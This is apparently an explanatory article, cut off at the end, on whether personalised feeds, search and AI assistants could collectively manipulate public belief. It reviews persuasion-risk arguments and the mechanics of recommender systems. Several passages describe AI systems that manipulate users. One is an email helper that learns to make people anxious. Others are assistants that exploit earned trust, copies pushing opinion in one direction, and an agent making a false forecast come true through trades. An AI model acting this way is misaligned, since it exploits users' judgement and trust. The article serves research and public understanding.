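# Personal Information Filters and the Collective Manipulation of Populations

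## What are personal filters, and how could many of them together sway a society?

A personal filter is any system that selects, ranks or summarises information for one particular person. Examples include social network feeds, search engines that adjust their results to the searcher, and AI assistants that look things up and write an answer. Nobody can read everything published in a day, so some selection is necessary. Newspaper editors did this long before software, but they gave all their readers the same front page, whereas a personal filter gives each reader a different selection. Personal filters usually rely on pooling, which means using what a company learns from many people to decide what to show or say to each of them.

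Since about 2010, critics have worried that such filters narrow what individuals know. That worry has led to the larger claim that many filters together could shift or even control the beliefs of a whole society, whether by accident, by their owners' design or through coordination among the systems themselves. Some writers expect the result to be catastrophic. A person can accept some parts of this claim and reject others.

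### One story, two readers

Suppose a city council votes to charge drivers who enter the centre. The council publishes one document about it and the local paper publishes one article. Two residents, a courier who drives a van and a retired teacher with asthma, are about to hear the news.

The courier and the teacher both open a social app over breakfast. Its feed runs on a recommender system, software that ranks items by the engagement it predicts from each user, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time and likes. The courier, who has lingered over posts about fuel prices, gets an angry video by another driver. The teacher gets a neighbour's post about exhaust fumes outside the school. The paper's article sits far down both feeds. Neither of them went looking for the story, which is common. Americans divide about evenly between people who seek news out and people who usually come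 across it, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026).

Later both type "city centre charge" into a search engine. Search results have traditionally depended much more on the words typed than on who typed them, but Google is changing that. BGR's *Say Goodbye To Generic Results* describes an optional feature, introduced in January 2026, that lets Google's conversational search draw on a user's email and photos. In one of Google's examples, a user asks for a long-lasting coat for a trip without naming the destination; the system finds a March trip to Chicago in the user's email and recommends something windproof. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Expansion Of Personal Intelligence Will Change SEO* reported that by late 2026 Google was also tailoring the AI-written summaries above its search results to each user's recent searches. So the courier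 and the teacher could read different summaries of the charge above much the same list of links.

In the evening they each ask an AI assistant whether the charge will affect them. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to write, summarise and converse. It retrieves a few documents and composes a reply, and it can also use notes from earlier conversations if it stores them. The courier's reply opens with the daily cost and the exemptions for cleaner vans. The teacher's opens with air quality. Both replies may be accurate and more useful than the article. But the filter now selects individual facts, their order and their caveats, rather than whole articles, and the two residents may not have read a single sentence in common.

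A summary can also replace its source. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that across 27 markets, 9% of people use chatbots for news, and 4% of people, fewer than half of those users, say they always or often click through to the original story. Those who click through are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news, so at least some of them treat the summary with caution.

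### How much already passes through them

Feeds have become the most widely used route to news, according to a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The lead is small. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports shares of 54% for social media and video networks, 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps. In the United States, 13% of adults now call social media their most important way of getting news, up from 5% in 2022, and another 45% call it important, according to Pew Research Center's *What is your civic personality?*. Search reaches more people, though less often, with 63% of American adults getting news that way at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes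 to Search*.

AI assistants are a much smaller source of news. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% between 2025 and 2026, and that only 1% of people named one as their main source. In the youngest age group, 17% use them for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, or roughly 3% of all adults. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a December 2025 poll in which 1% of Americans went to a chatbot first when a story broke, compared with 36% who went to a preferred news organisation and 28% who went to a search engine.

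These figures probably understate the reach of assistants, because a person who asks one what a tariff does, or whether a vaccine is safe, may not count the answer as news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey in which 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 11% two years earlier, and 57% had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine, many of them presumably without asking for one. Three-quarters of those who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. But convenience explains the habit better than trust does, since 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources.

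Companies are also building assistants that do not wait for a question. Google's Daily Brief, a morning digest drawn from a user's email and calendar, ranks items by the user's goals and adjusts to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (Android Central, *Google's new Gemini features*, 2026). It launched for paying subscribers in May 2026, and by September Google was opening it to free users in the United States (Gangwar, *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*, 2026). OpenAI, which reports 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), used to offer a daily digest called Pulse, which researched topics overnight using past chats and stored memory. It now directs users to scheduled briefings instead (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Pulse*), and since August free users can set up to three scheduled tasks (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). In September OpenAI launched "dots", always-on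 agents that do research and message their user unprompted (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026). Dots were first available to Pro subscribers, and Plus subscribers got access on 2 December (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

AI agents are widely available, but two-thirds of the people in the survey that Simon describes had not used one in the previous week. Still, it seems clear that companies want to build agents that know their users well. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* quotes an internal Google roadmap, first reported by Business Insider: "We cannot build the most personal knowledge agent without knowing you extremely well."

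### From one screen to a society

The courier and the teacher saw different things. To get from there to a society whose beliefs have moved takes five links.

1. Filters shape what people see. The ranking or the summary has to change what reaches people, over and above what they would have picked for themselves.
2. Filters learn from everyone. The angry video topped the courier's feed because other drivers had watched it to the end, and the courier's own reaction will in turn affect what the next driver sees.
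3. This gives filters influence over beliefs. A person can watch a video, enjoy it and think exactly what they thought before, so exposure alone does not establish this link.
4. Individual effects add up instead of cancelling. If the courier moves one notch against the charge and the teacher moves one notch in favour, average opinion in the city has not moved at all.
5. Someone or something directs the sum, or it drifts somewhere harmful with nobody directing it. The director could be a company, a government, an outsider who has learned to game the ranking, or conceivably the AI systems themselves. Drift needs no director, only many systems that pursue the same measure of success and share the same side effects.

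Requiring all five links to hold is demanding. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The 80% figure is invented, and the links are surely not independent, since a company with enough data to make its filters influential is also well placed to direct them. Each link is also a matter of degree. Still, because the argument needs all five, evidence for one link cannot replace evidence for the others. An experiment might prove that a new ranking changes what millions of people see without showing whether any of them believes anything different.

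### Fragmentation, homogenisation and steering

People who worry about personal filters often have different endings in mind, and two of these endings are close to opposites.

Fragmentation means that everyone sees a different picture of the world. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu describe an extreme form in Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*. They argue that once a language model can write a new article as cheaply as it can reuse an old one, there is no reason for two people to receive the same text. Each person would then live in a private bubble, and in their view a society without a shared picture of the world cannot make sensible collective decisions. Their essay is an opinion piece that makes a forecast and offers no measurements.

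Homogenisation is a loss of variety in what people think or write because they rely on the same or similar systems. One direct cause is that developers commonly train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, pooled into a single average score. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that a few thousand participants then determine the manner of a model that serves billions, and that minority preferences vanish in the average. For example, if 60% of the raters like blunt answers, everyone gets blunt answers. Gârbacea's remedy is a model that adapts to each user, which can reduce homogenisation but push towards fragmentation. Gârbacea concedes that this approach has its own risks, including filter bubbles and psychological manipulation, but considers them manageable.

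Steering is the deliberate use of many personal filters to move a population in a chosen direction. Suppose the road charge goes to a referendum and the owner of a popular app wants it to pass. To win support, the app could show stories about exemptions for small firms to the courier and stories about hospital admissions for asthma to the teacher. To either user, this would look like ordinary personalisation, and only somebody who compared many users' screens could detect the common direction. Steering does not require fragmentation, since an owner could also give all users the same varied and respectable news with one slight tilt in it.

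A finding about one of these outcomes may therefore be weak evidence about another. Proof that most people's feeds contain plenty of opposing views would ease concerns about fragmentation, but it would do almost nothing to rule out steering.

### Bubbles, echo chambers and control

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 for the personal world of information that algorithms assemble around a user. Here it means a narrowed range of information that results from a system's personalised selection. The term describes only what a user is exposed to, so a gardener whose feed contains only gardens is in a filter bubble without having been manipulated.

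Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Suppose a company set its assistant to bring up the road charge only late at night, when the courier's messages showed worry about money. That would be manipulation even if the courier read six newspapers a day. Persuasion is the wider term for changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the means are fair or not. If sound figures on air pollution change the teacher's mind, that is persuasion few people would object to.

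Influence is much weaker than control. A filter influences people if it leads them to beliefs they would not otherwise have held. To control them, somebody would have to choose the result beforehand and get it reliably, despite rival messages, personal experience and people who notice and push back. Advertisers, for example, influence purchases without controlling buyers. But when opinion is evenly split, even a modest influence can decide a vote. Personal filters also supply a constant stream of data on how each person responds, which advertisers long lacked and which an operator could use to adjust its approach. These data mostly record behaviour, however, so a click on an article about the charge does not reveal what the courier thinks of the charge.

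The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drew another distinction, between two ways a group can lose touch with outside views. In an epistemic bubble, some sources are missing, perhaps without anyone intending it, so members don't hear the relevant facts or arguments. In an echo chamber, members hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Exposure to the missing sources can burst an epistemic bubble, but in an echo chamber it may achieve nothing, or may confirm what members already expected of their opponents. Even an intelligent person who reasons carefully from the sources they trust will go wrong if somebody has corrupted that trust.

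Researchers dispute how many people live in either condition. A personal filter can easily produce something like an epistemic bubble, since every ranking leaves things out. An echo chamber also requires someone to teach distrust of outside sources, and the teachers have usually been people, such as broadcasters, party leaders and friends. AI assistants might change this. The Reuters Institute found that about a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a source is. If an assistant's answers to that question consistently leaned one way, they would affect whom its users trust as well as what they see, and sending those users a wider range of articles would not fix the problem.

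## Who has argued that this could end in catastrophe, and how does the argument run?

The first people to describe a personal news filter in detail welcomed the prospect. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined software that would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast on the planet and write each reader a personal summary. This newspaper would come in "an edition of one", as he put it in a passage reproduced in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He called it the "Daily Me" and liked that readers' own interests would count for more in the choice of news.

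### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier called software agents "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation*, also from 1995. He argued that if people see the world through agents, advertisers will learn to control the agents. Agents also have more in common with each other than people do, so they would narrow what everyone sees. And an agent works from a crude model of its user's interests, then shows the user a simplified world that matches and so confirms the model. Lanier worried most that people would simplify themselves to make the software look clever. A companion essay, *My Problem with Agents*, adds that firms would study the insides of agents in order to attract them, as flowers attract bees, while people without that knowledge would become invisible online. Search engine optimisation is a similar practice.

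The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this worry to democracy in the book *Republic.com* (2001) and a shorter essay, *Democracy and the Internet* (2001). In the essay, he argued that a varied society needs encounters that people did not choose and experiences that most of them share, and that perfect filtering would remove both. He saw the danger in group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. They hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views to keep the group's good opinion. In one experiment, French citizens became more critical of the United States and its economic aid after discussing it together.

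In Sunstein's account, people do most of the filtering themselves. Eli Pariser drew attention to the filtering done by companies. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview, Pariser recalls comparing Google results with a friend and finding them almost entirely different. A comparison between two people proves little about search engines in general. Still, someone who buys a partisan newspaper knows it is partisan, whereas the user of a personal filter may not know that it has left anything out. Pariser also noted that what people click on differs from what they need to know.

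None of these writers predicted the end of civilisation, and Sunstein thought the internet was a great benefit in many ways. It takes a further argument to show that damage to democracy could lead to catastrophe. Writers on the subject usually mean an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and so would a permanent worldwide dictatorship. A news feed cannot cause either directly, so the arguments concern the disasters a badly informed society would fail to prevent, or who would end up ruling it.

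### Kokotajlo: better tools for ideologies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasts of AI development, argued in a 2020 essay that "persuasion tools" could end in catastrophe. These tools include chatbots, analysers that test which messages work on whom, and coaches that advise a human persuader during a conversation. They also include "feeders", Kokotajlo's name for the recommender systems and search engines that select people's daily information. Feeders are on the list partly because Kokotajlo considered selective reporting a much bigger problem than fake news.

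1. AI progress improves persuasion tools, which can learn constantly from the entire population. Older propagandists had to rely on slow and noisy feedback.
2. Defences against persuasion improve more slowly.
3. Ideologies use the tools to keep their members and win new ones. The largest ideologies have the most money and data, so they get the best tools.
4. The world therefore ends up with fewer and stronger ideologies, and people become harder to reach with evidence against their own side.
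5. A society in that condition is worse at noticing and solving its problems, including war and dangerous AI.

Conclusion: persuasion tools make a catastrophe more likely, even if they never cause one directly.

Pooling data across users matters a great deal because it would give a tool more experience than any human persuader has. Kokotajlo imagines a tool that draws on millions of conversations with similar people to predict which challenge will fluster someone, choose when to drop the subject kindly, and estimate how likely that person is to have quietly changed their mind by next week. Small advantages can also compound. Kokotajlo suggests that a 10% higher rate of spread would be a big deal for an idea. If two ideas start with equal support and one wins 10% more converts at each round of retelling, it will be winning about 2.6 times as many by the tenth round (1.1 to the tenth power).

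That sum assumes that the rival idea stays the same, and the argument is weakest there because it needs a reason why defences would fall behind. Kokotajlo admitted that both tools and defences had improved over the years and that it was unclear which had gained more. The evidence for a coming shift was mostly historical, such as the printing press's possible role in Europe's religious wars, together with an impression that public reasoning had deteriorated over the previous decade. One reader replied that writing and radio had become more truthful as more voices joined in. Kokotajlo answered that science and business do seem to reward truth, but religion and politics do not, though neither of them had measurements. Kokotajlo also conceded that if every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. So the argument depends on unequal access, which depends as much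 on companies and governments as on technology.

Kokotajlo thought AI-driven propaganda was unlikely to drive the world insane, and predicted a much milder, gradual deterioration. Kokotajlo put the chance that persuasion tools matter more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, at 5%. But even a small deterioration seemed worth worrying about to Kokotajlo, because a society that reasons slightly worse might miss its last chance to control AI.

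### Barnes: the assistant that earns its user's trust

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, asked how persuasive AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe. The paper defines three abilities and estimates the chance of each.

| Ability | What would count | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | People talk to an AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie to them. About half then trust it above other sources for the next few days. | 15% |
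| Companion bot | After some months, about half of users have an emotional bond with the AI, which sways their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. | 30% |
| Assistant bot | About half of users expect the AI to know better than their friends on questions they cannot check, and let it filter most of their information. | 30% |

Each figure is the chance that the ability becomes technically possible, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI can carry out long-range strategic plans. An extremely persuasive assistant that arrived at the same time as AI capable of such planning would not count, because Barnes thinks that by then people should worry more about AI systems seeking power for themselves. Barnes called the figures "very made-up numbers".

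The assistant matters most for personal filters, and the argument about it goes like this.

1. An assistant proves reliable on things its user can check, such as opening hours and how to fill in a form.
2. The user comes to trust it on things they cannot check, and lets it select and summarise most of what they read.
3. On those questions, nothing holds the assistant to the truth. Developers can cheaply ask people whether an answer pleased or persuaded them, but need experts to find out whether it was right. Alternatively, whoever controls the assistant chooses the answer.
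4. Ideologies then pass from person to person, and from parents to children, with fewer losses and distortions. Truth matters less to an ideology's survival, and aggressive spreading matters more.
5. People fear manipulation by other groups' AI systems, so they keep themselves and their children to their own.

The argument ends with society either settling into stable authoritarianism or splitting into isolated groups, and in both cases losing much of its ability to discover that it is wrong.

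The same trusted assistant could produce either of these endings. If one government controls all the assistants, the result is authoritarian, and if each group has its own, the groups drift apart. In Barnes's central scenario for ten years ahead, which is milder than either ending, authoritarian states control their people noticeably better, democracies become more polarised, and a small percentage of their citizens hold some crazy opinions.

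The doubtful step in the argument is from trusting an assistant to hearing little else. It is reasonable to trust a source on hard questions because it got the easy ones right, as people do with doctors. But someone can trust an assistant with their tax return and still argue about tax policy with their brother-in-law. The argument holds only if the assistant crowds out relatives, television and other apps. That has not happened yet, at least for news, where the Reuters Institute found hardly anyone relying mainly on a chatbot. This does not refute Barnes's forecast, which was about what would be possible, and Barnes expected adoption to take several years. But it does mean that an assistant's capability is not enough to make people abandon their other sources.

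Barnes estimated that the threat was perhaps a tenth the size of standard alignment failure, and added that about a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios might involve society-wide persuasion. Barnes also warned that most past alarms about declining public reasoning had been wrong, and asked for a higher standard of evidence for this one.

A reply to the essay argued that Barnes had set the bar too high. The commenter imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubling the effect of propaganda, so that an hour a week of one-sided content moved people four percentile points along the political spectrum instead of two. The ideologies with the best tools would then gain ground, even without charming chatbots. The two-point figure was only an illustration, and the commenter wished someone would collect real data.

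### Has evolution made people hard to manipulate?

Barnes's more basic objection was that natural selection should have left few simple tricks a stranger can use to change what a person does about anything important, because early humans probably gained from manipulating each other and lost from being easy to manipulate. The historical record fits this argument. MKUltra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Studies of propaganda that did find effects tended to find small ones, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, though often from only minutes of television a week.

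*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a literature review from April 2026, reaches a similar view of the classic techniques. Asking for a small favour before a large one explains only about 2–3% of the variation in whether people comply. Opening with an outrageous request and then retreating to a modest one works better at first. In a recent replication, it raised the share of people who agreed from 34% to 51%. But a meta-analysis found no significant effect on whether people then did what they had agreed to do. The review concludes that AI "hyper-persuasion" of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at present. That may underestimate AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI already beats expert human persuaders in text conversations, although beating a human persuader is still far from controlling the listener.

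The evolutionary argument is sound for short encounters with people one has no reason to trust, but not for an assistant that someone has used every day for two years. People need to learn from others, so evolution presumably gave them ways to decide whom to trust rather than making them distrust everybody. One obvious way is to check whether someone has a good record of useful advice. An assistant can earn that record honestly and influence its user afterwards. Barnes could therefore accept the objection and still rate the companion and assistant scenarios as twice as probable as the one in which an AI wins over a wary stranger.

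One large effect in the review bears directly on filters. In experiments of the kind that the psychologist Solomon Asch began, people who hear a unanimous group give an obviously wrong answer go along with it about a third of the time. A filter can change how unanimous other people appear to be. However, a single dissenter cuts the conformity rate to between 5% and 10%, even if the dissenter is wrong too. A filter that worked by faking agreement would therefore have to hide almost every dissenting voice, which is hard to do when a person also talks to friends and uses another app. The review finds far less research on the slow influence of an AI companion, which is the case the evolutionary argument does not settle.

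### Critch and Russell: harm that nobody intended

Kokotajlo's and Barnes's arguments usually involve someone who wants to win. In *TASRA*, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) classify large-scale risks from AI by who is responsible for them, and several of their cases involve no bad intentions. They illustrate these with fictional stories, two of which are about everyday advice.

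In "The Indulging Advice Bot", developers test a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. After six months, users report large benefits and almost no regrets. A free version spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress. One person alone would usually get over the thought of quitting a job or a degree, but when whole groups of friends get the same advice, they discover that the others are thinking about quitting too, and they leave together. Unemployment rises and education suffers. The developers missed this in testing because they had not recruited groups of friends.

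"The Cynical Email Helper" is about a tool that drafts replies and privately explains each one to the user. When Julia invites the user to a party, the helper suggests arriving an hour late and not mentioning the user's earlier plans with Kevin, since Julia might be jealous or offended. The tool learns from how often people send its drafts. They send more of them when the explanation has made them slightly nervous, so the tool learns to make them nervous. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes more secretive, more anxious and easier to offend. The company never wanted this, and might have noticed it by asking users how they felt about their email.

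The stories share an argument, which has three premises.

1. Developers judge a system by its effects on separate users, or by how much people use it.
2. Some harms appear only when people who know each other all use the system, and other harms increase use.
3. A popular system can reach much of a population before anyone recognises the pattern.

Conclusion: a system that seems to help each of its users can harm their society, without anyone having chosen that.

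Critch and Russell propose "scope sensitivity" as part of the solution, meaning that a system should act differently, and usually more cautiously, when more copies of it are running. A bot can send one person to Central Park for a pleasant lunchtime walk, but if a million copies each send someone at once, the crowd will spoil the walk for everyone. Each copy would therefore need at least a rough estimate of how many others are running, which requires some communication between them, perhaps through human supervisors.

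This works well for parks, because everybody agrees that overcrowding is bad and the copies can recommend different parks. It is much harder for opinions. Suppose an assistant with 300,000 users in one city leans slightly in favour of the road charge. If it were made to lean the other way for half of them, somebody would have to decide how many people hear which view, and that decision would also be a kind of steering. The channel through which the copies learn about each other could also help them push in the same direction. Extra caution as the number of users grows seems the safer half of the proposal.

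Somebody might well notice such a pattern in time. Journalists investigate popular products, and competitors could win users from an email tool that makes people miserable. *TASRA* partly answers this objection with another story, in which employees notice the harm, but the product is profitable and so opaque that an outside audit proves nothing. That story is believable, but the harm in it is no longer an accident, because the company is ignoring it.

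The argument has a bigger gap between these harms and a catastrophe. The advice bot causes unemployment and the email helper causes mistrust, but neither story ends in collapse or extinction. In the paper's detailed extinction scenario, automated industries no longer depend on people. The email helper contributes to a catastrophe only if one adds Kokotajlo's premise that a society in worse shape copes worse with other dangers.

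### Bergstrom and Ogbunu: a private world for each person

In Scientific American, Bergstrom and Ogbunu forecast a private bubble for each reader, which would arise without anyone trying to persuade readers and without any accident. In their example, a fan of the Ohio State football team gets articles and podcasts made for nobody else, then invented scandals about a rival team, until the fan no longer shares the same picture of the sport even with another Ohio State fan. They then ask what the same treatment would do to religion, education and politics. They think private bubbles would form even if companies designed the systems purely for their users' benefit, and they expect commercial pressure to make matters worse.

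Their argument assumes that different texts produce different beliefs, but the courier's and the teacher's replies about the road charge could differ and both be accurate. Two articles that one model writes from the same documents might agree with each other more than two rival newspapers did. Lanier expected this sameness in 1995, and *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that feedback loops between people and AI systems already cause homogenisation, and that fragmentation may follow. A society can make decisions without complete agreement, but it probably needs some common facts, such as who won the last election. Invented scandals about public officials would threaten agreement on such facts more than personalised prose would.

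### What writers have added since 2025

Recent authors tend to treat damaged public reasoning as one cause of catastrophe among several. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, sets out three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will make each other worse, and the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. Disinformation is one of these harms, along with cyberattacks, surveillance, biological weapons and unemployment. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate, and notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. Relying on many harms makes the argument easier to accept but harder to test. If no single harm has to be large, an experiment that finds only a small effect from personal filters is weak evidence against it.

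Others are more concerned with who gains power. According to Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warns that a gradual loss of people's ability to understand the world could help a small elite take control, and could be as dangerous as an AI-assisted coup. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a slower loss of power as people rely on AI agents to process information for them. It also raises a possibility missing from the earlier arguments, that an agent with enough access could make a false belief look true, for instance by placing trades that move the market to match its own mistaken forecast.

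*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is closest to Barnes. It suggests that in a world full of persuasive AI, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they use most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also takes super-persuasion seriously, but adds that people might become so wary of persuasion that they reject good arguments and useful advice from AI. Teaching everyone to distrust AI would reduce the first danger but make the second worse.

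Experts outside this small group of writers also take the worry seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, lists as a risk personalised misinformation that creates filter bubbles and undermines shared reality. One anonymous participant wrote that nobody has a viable defence against it. But concern is weak evidence that the mechanism works, especially when the writers draw on each other, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws on Barnes.

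The review by Yang and colleagues carries more weight because it collects experimental findings. Its thirty authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several researchers who run persuasion experiments. Besides persuasion and feedback loops, they stress cognitive offloading, or letting software do one's thinking. Kokotajlo and Barnes paid little attention to this, although it resembles Lanier's old complaint that people would make themselves dumber to suit their agents. Yang and colleagues also believe that AI could improve how societies reason more than any earlier technology has, but they do not expect this to happen by default.

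## How do personal filters pool what they learn about people?

Kokotajlo's argument depends on tools learning from a whole population. Companies already learn this way by comparing users with each other, running experiments on them and training shared models on their reactions. AI agents can also pass information to one another directly.

### Learning from similar people

*Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994), an early example from the MIT Media Lab, describes an email agent that tracked what its user did with each message and suggested what to do with the next one. A new agent had no data about its user, so the researchers let it request suggestions from other people's agents. They tested this on the mail of two graduate students, about 100 messages each. Alone, the new user's agent needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently. With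 help from the other student's agent, it made accurate, high-confidence suggestions from the start. For each kind of message, it kept a trust score for the other agent, which rose whenever that agent correctly predicted what the new user would do. Two students in one research group probably treat their mail more alike than strangers do, so the test may overstate how well the method works.

In the same year, *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) moved the comparison to a server. Readers of Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion boards, rated articles from 1 to 5. The server measured how closely each pair of readers had agreed in the past and used that to predict how each would rate a new article. In the paper's example, Ken usually agrees with Meg and disagrees with Lee. If Meg likes an article and Lee dislikes it, both facts raise Ken's predicted score. The readers didn't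 need to know each other, and ratings under a pseudonym worked as well as signed ones. Resnick and colleagues already worried about a "fracture of the global village into many small tribes", although they thought people who belonged to several groups might carry good ideas from one to another.

This method is called collaborative filtering. A later version, matrix factorisation, did very well in a competition to predict Netflix users' film ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, who were on the winning team, give this formula:

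predicted rating = μ + b(user) + b(item) + q(item) · p(user)

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The two b terms are biases, which account for people who rate everything generously and items that please nearly everyone. The last term covers taste. Each user and each item has a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, and the software multiplies the user's list by the item's list number by number and adds up the results.

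Suppose four residents have rated posts about the road charge, and each list holds only one number. The ratings are invented.

| | Fuel-price post | Exhaust-fumes post | Angry driver's video | Clean-air report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 4 | 2 | ? | 1 |
| Plumber | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Teacher | 3 | 5 | ? | 4 |
| Nurse | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers reproduce every known rating:

- The average is 3.
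- The video has a bias of +1 and the report −1. The other two posts have 0.
- The teacher has a bias of +1 and the nurse −1. The courier and the plumber have 0.
- The taste number is +1 for the courier, the plumber, the fuel-price post and the video. It is −1 for everyone and everything else.

The courier's predicted rating for the video is therefore 3 + 0 + 1 + (1 × 1) = 5. The teacher's is 3 + 1 + 1 + (1 × −1) = 4, which is high only because the teacher rates everything generously.

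The software finds such numbers by starting with rough guesses, predicting each known rating and adjusting the numbers a little to reduce the error. These adjustments let one person's reaction change the predictions for other people. If the courier watches the video and rates it 2, the prediction was 3 too high. If the software adjusts by one-tenth of the error, the video's bias and its taste number both fall from 1 to 0.7. The prediction for any other driver with the courier's original numbers then drops from 5 to 4.4, while the prediction for someone with the teacher's numbers stays at 4. On a real platform, a single rating among thousands would move the numbers far less.

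No one has to decide in advance what each taste number measures. In the Netflix data, one of them separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious films with strong female leads. A news feed could presumably develop a number that tracks party loyalty in the same way, without asking anyone how they vote. Koren and colleagues note that purchases, searches and even mouse movements can replace ratings.

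### Experiments on users

Past behaviour is a poor guide to how people will react to something new, so companies run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. Most online experiments assign people to groups using an ID stored in their browser, according to Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010).

An ordinary A/B test keeps the groups fixed until it ends. A bandit algorithm instead shows the more successful version to more and more people while occasionally trying the others. A contextual bandit also learns which version works best for which people. If it had two headlines about the road charge, it might learn to show drivers the one about cost and parents the one about asthma, without an editor making that choice.

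Yahoo researchers tested this on the news panel of its front page, where human editors maintained a pool of articles and an algorithm chose which one to highlight (*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, 2010). *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used records of more than 33 million events to estimate that a contextual bandit would get 12.5% more clicks than an algorithm that ignored differences between readers. The advantage was larger when there was less data. Editors still decided which articles could appear, a limit that most social feeds lack.

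### Why a large platform can detect tiny effects

Most changes to a website do very little. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, report that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, and that effects in this kind of testing are typically below 1%. They give a rule for how many people each group needs:

n ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

The rule assumes the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose half the city supports the road charge, and an app's owner wants to know whether a new ranking raises support to 51%. For a yes-or-no question with an even split, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so each group needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 people. To detect a rise of 0.1 percentage points, each group needs 4 million, because an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people.

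Watching only the courier, however closely, would not reveal such an effect. The courier either supports the charge or doesn't, and may have changed sides because of a conversation at work. A local paper with 20,000 readers couldn't detect the effect either, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users could detect it while testing many other rankings.

Small samples can also mislead badly. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a study of 919 website visits in which rounding the corners of buttons and other elements appeared to raise clicks by 55%. They ran three experiments with roughly 2 to 3 million users each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

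But these tests count clicks, which don't show who supports a road charge. The owner would need honest survey answers from 80,000 people across the two groups to detect the one-point change, and from 8 million to detect the smaller one. The owner could count shares or petition signatures instead, but these are only rough signs of belief. Pooling therefore lets a platform adjust clicks much more precisely than opinions. AI assistants could narrow this gap, because people often tell assistants their opinions.

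Assistants already use the same methods to get more clicks. *InitGen* (2026) describes a system that suggests things for users to ask or do before they have typed anything. Giving different weight to active and less active users when learning from their clicks raised the share of suggestions clicked from 1.06% to 1.12%, with about 2.1 million suggestions shown in each group. By Kohavi's rule, about half a million per group would have been enough to detect this difference if each suggestion had gone to a different person. Before the change, frequent clickers saw 23% of the suggestions but made 43% of the clicks. Unless a company corrects for this imbalance, its filter learns disproportionately from the users who click most.

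### One model for everyone

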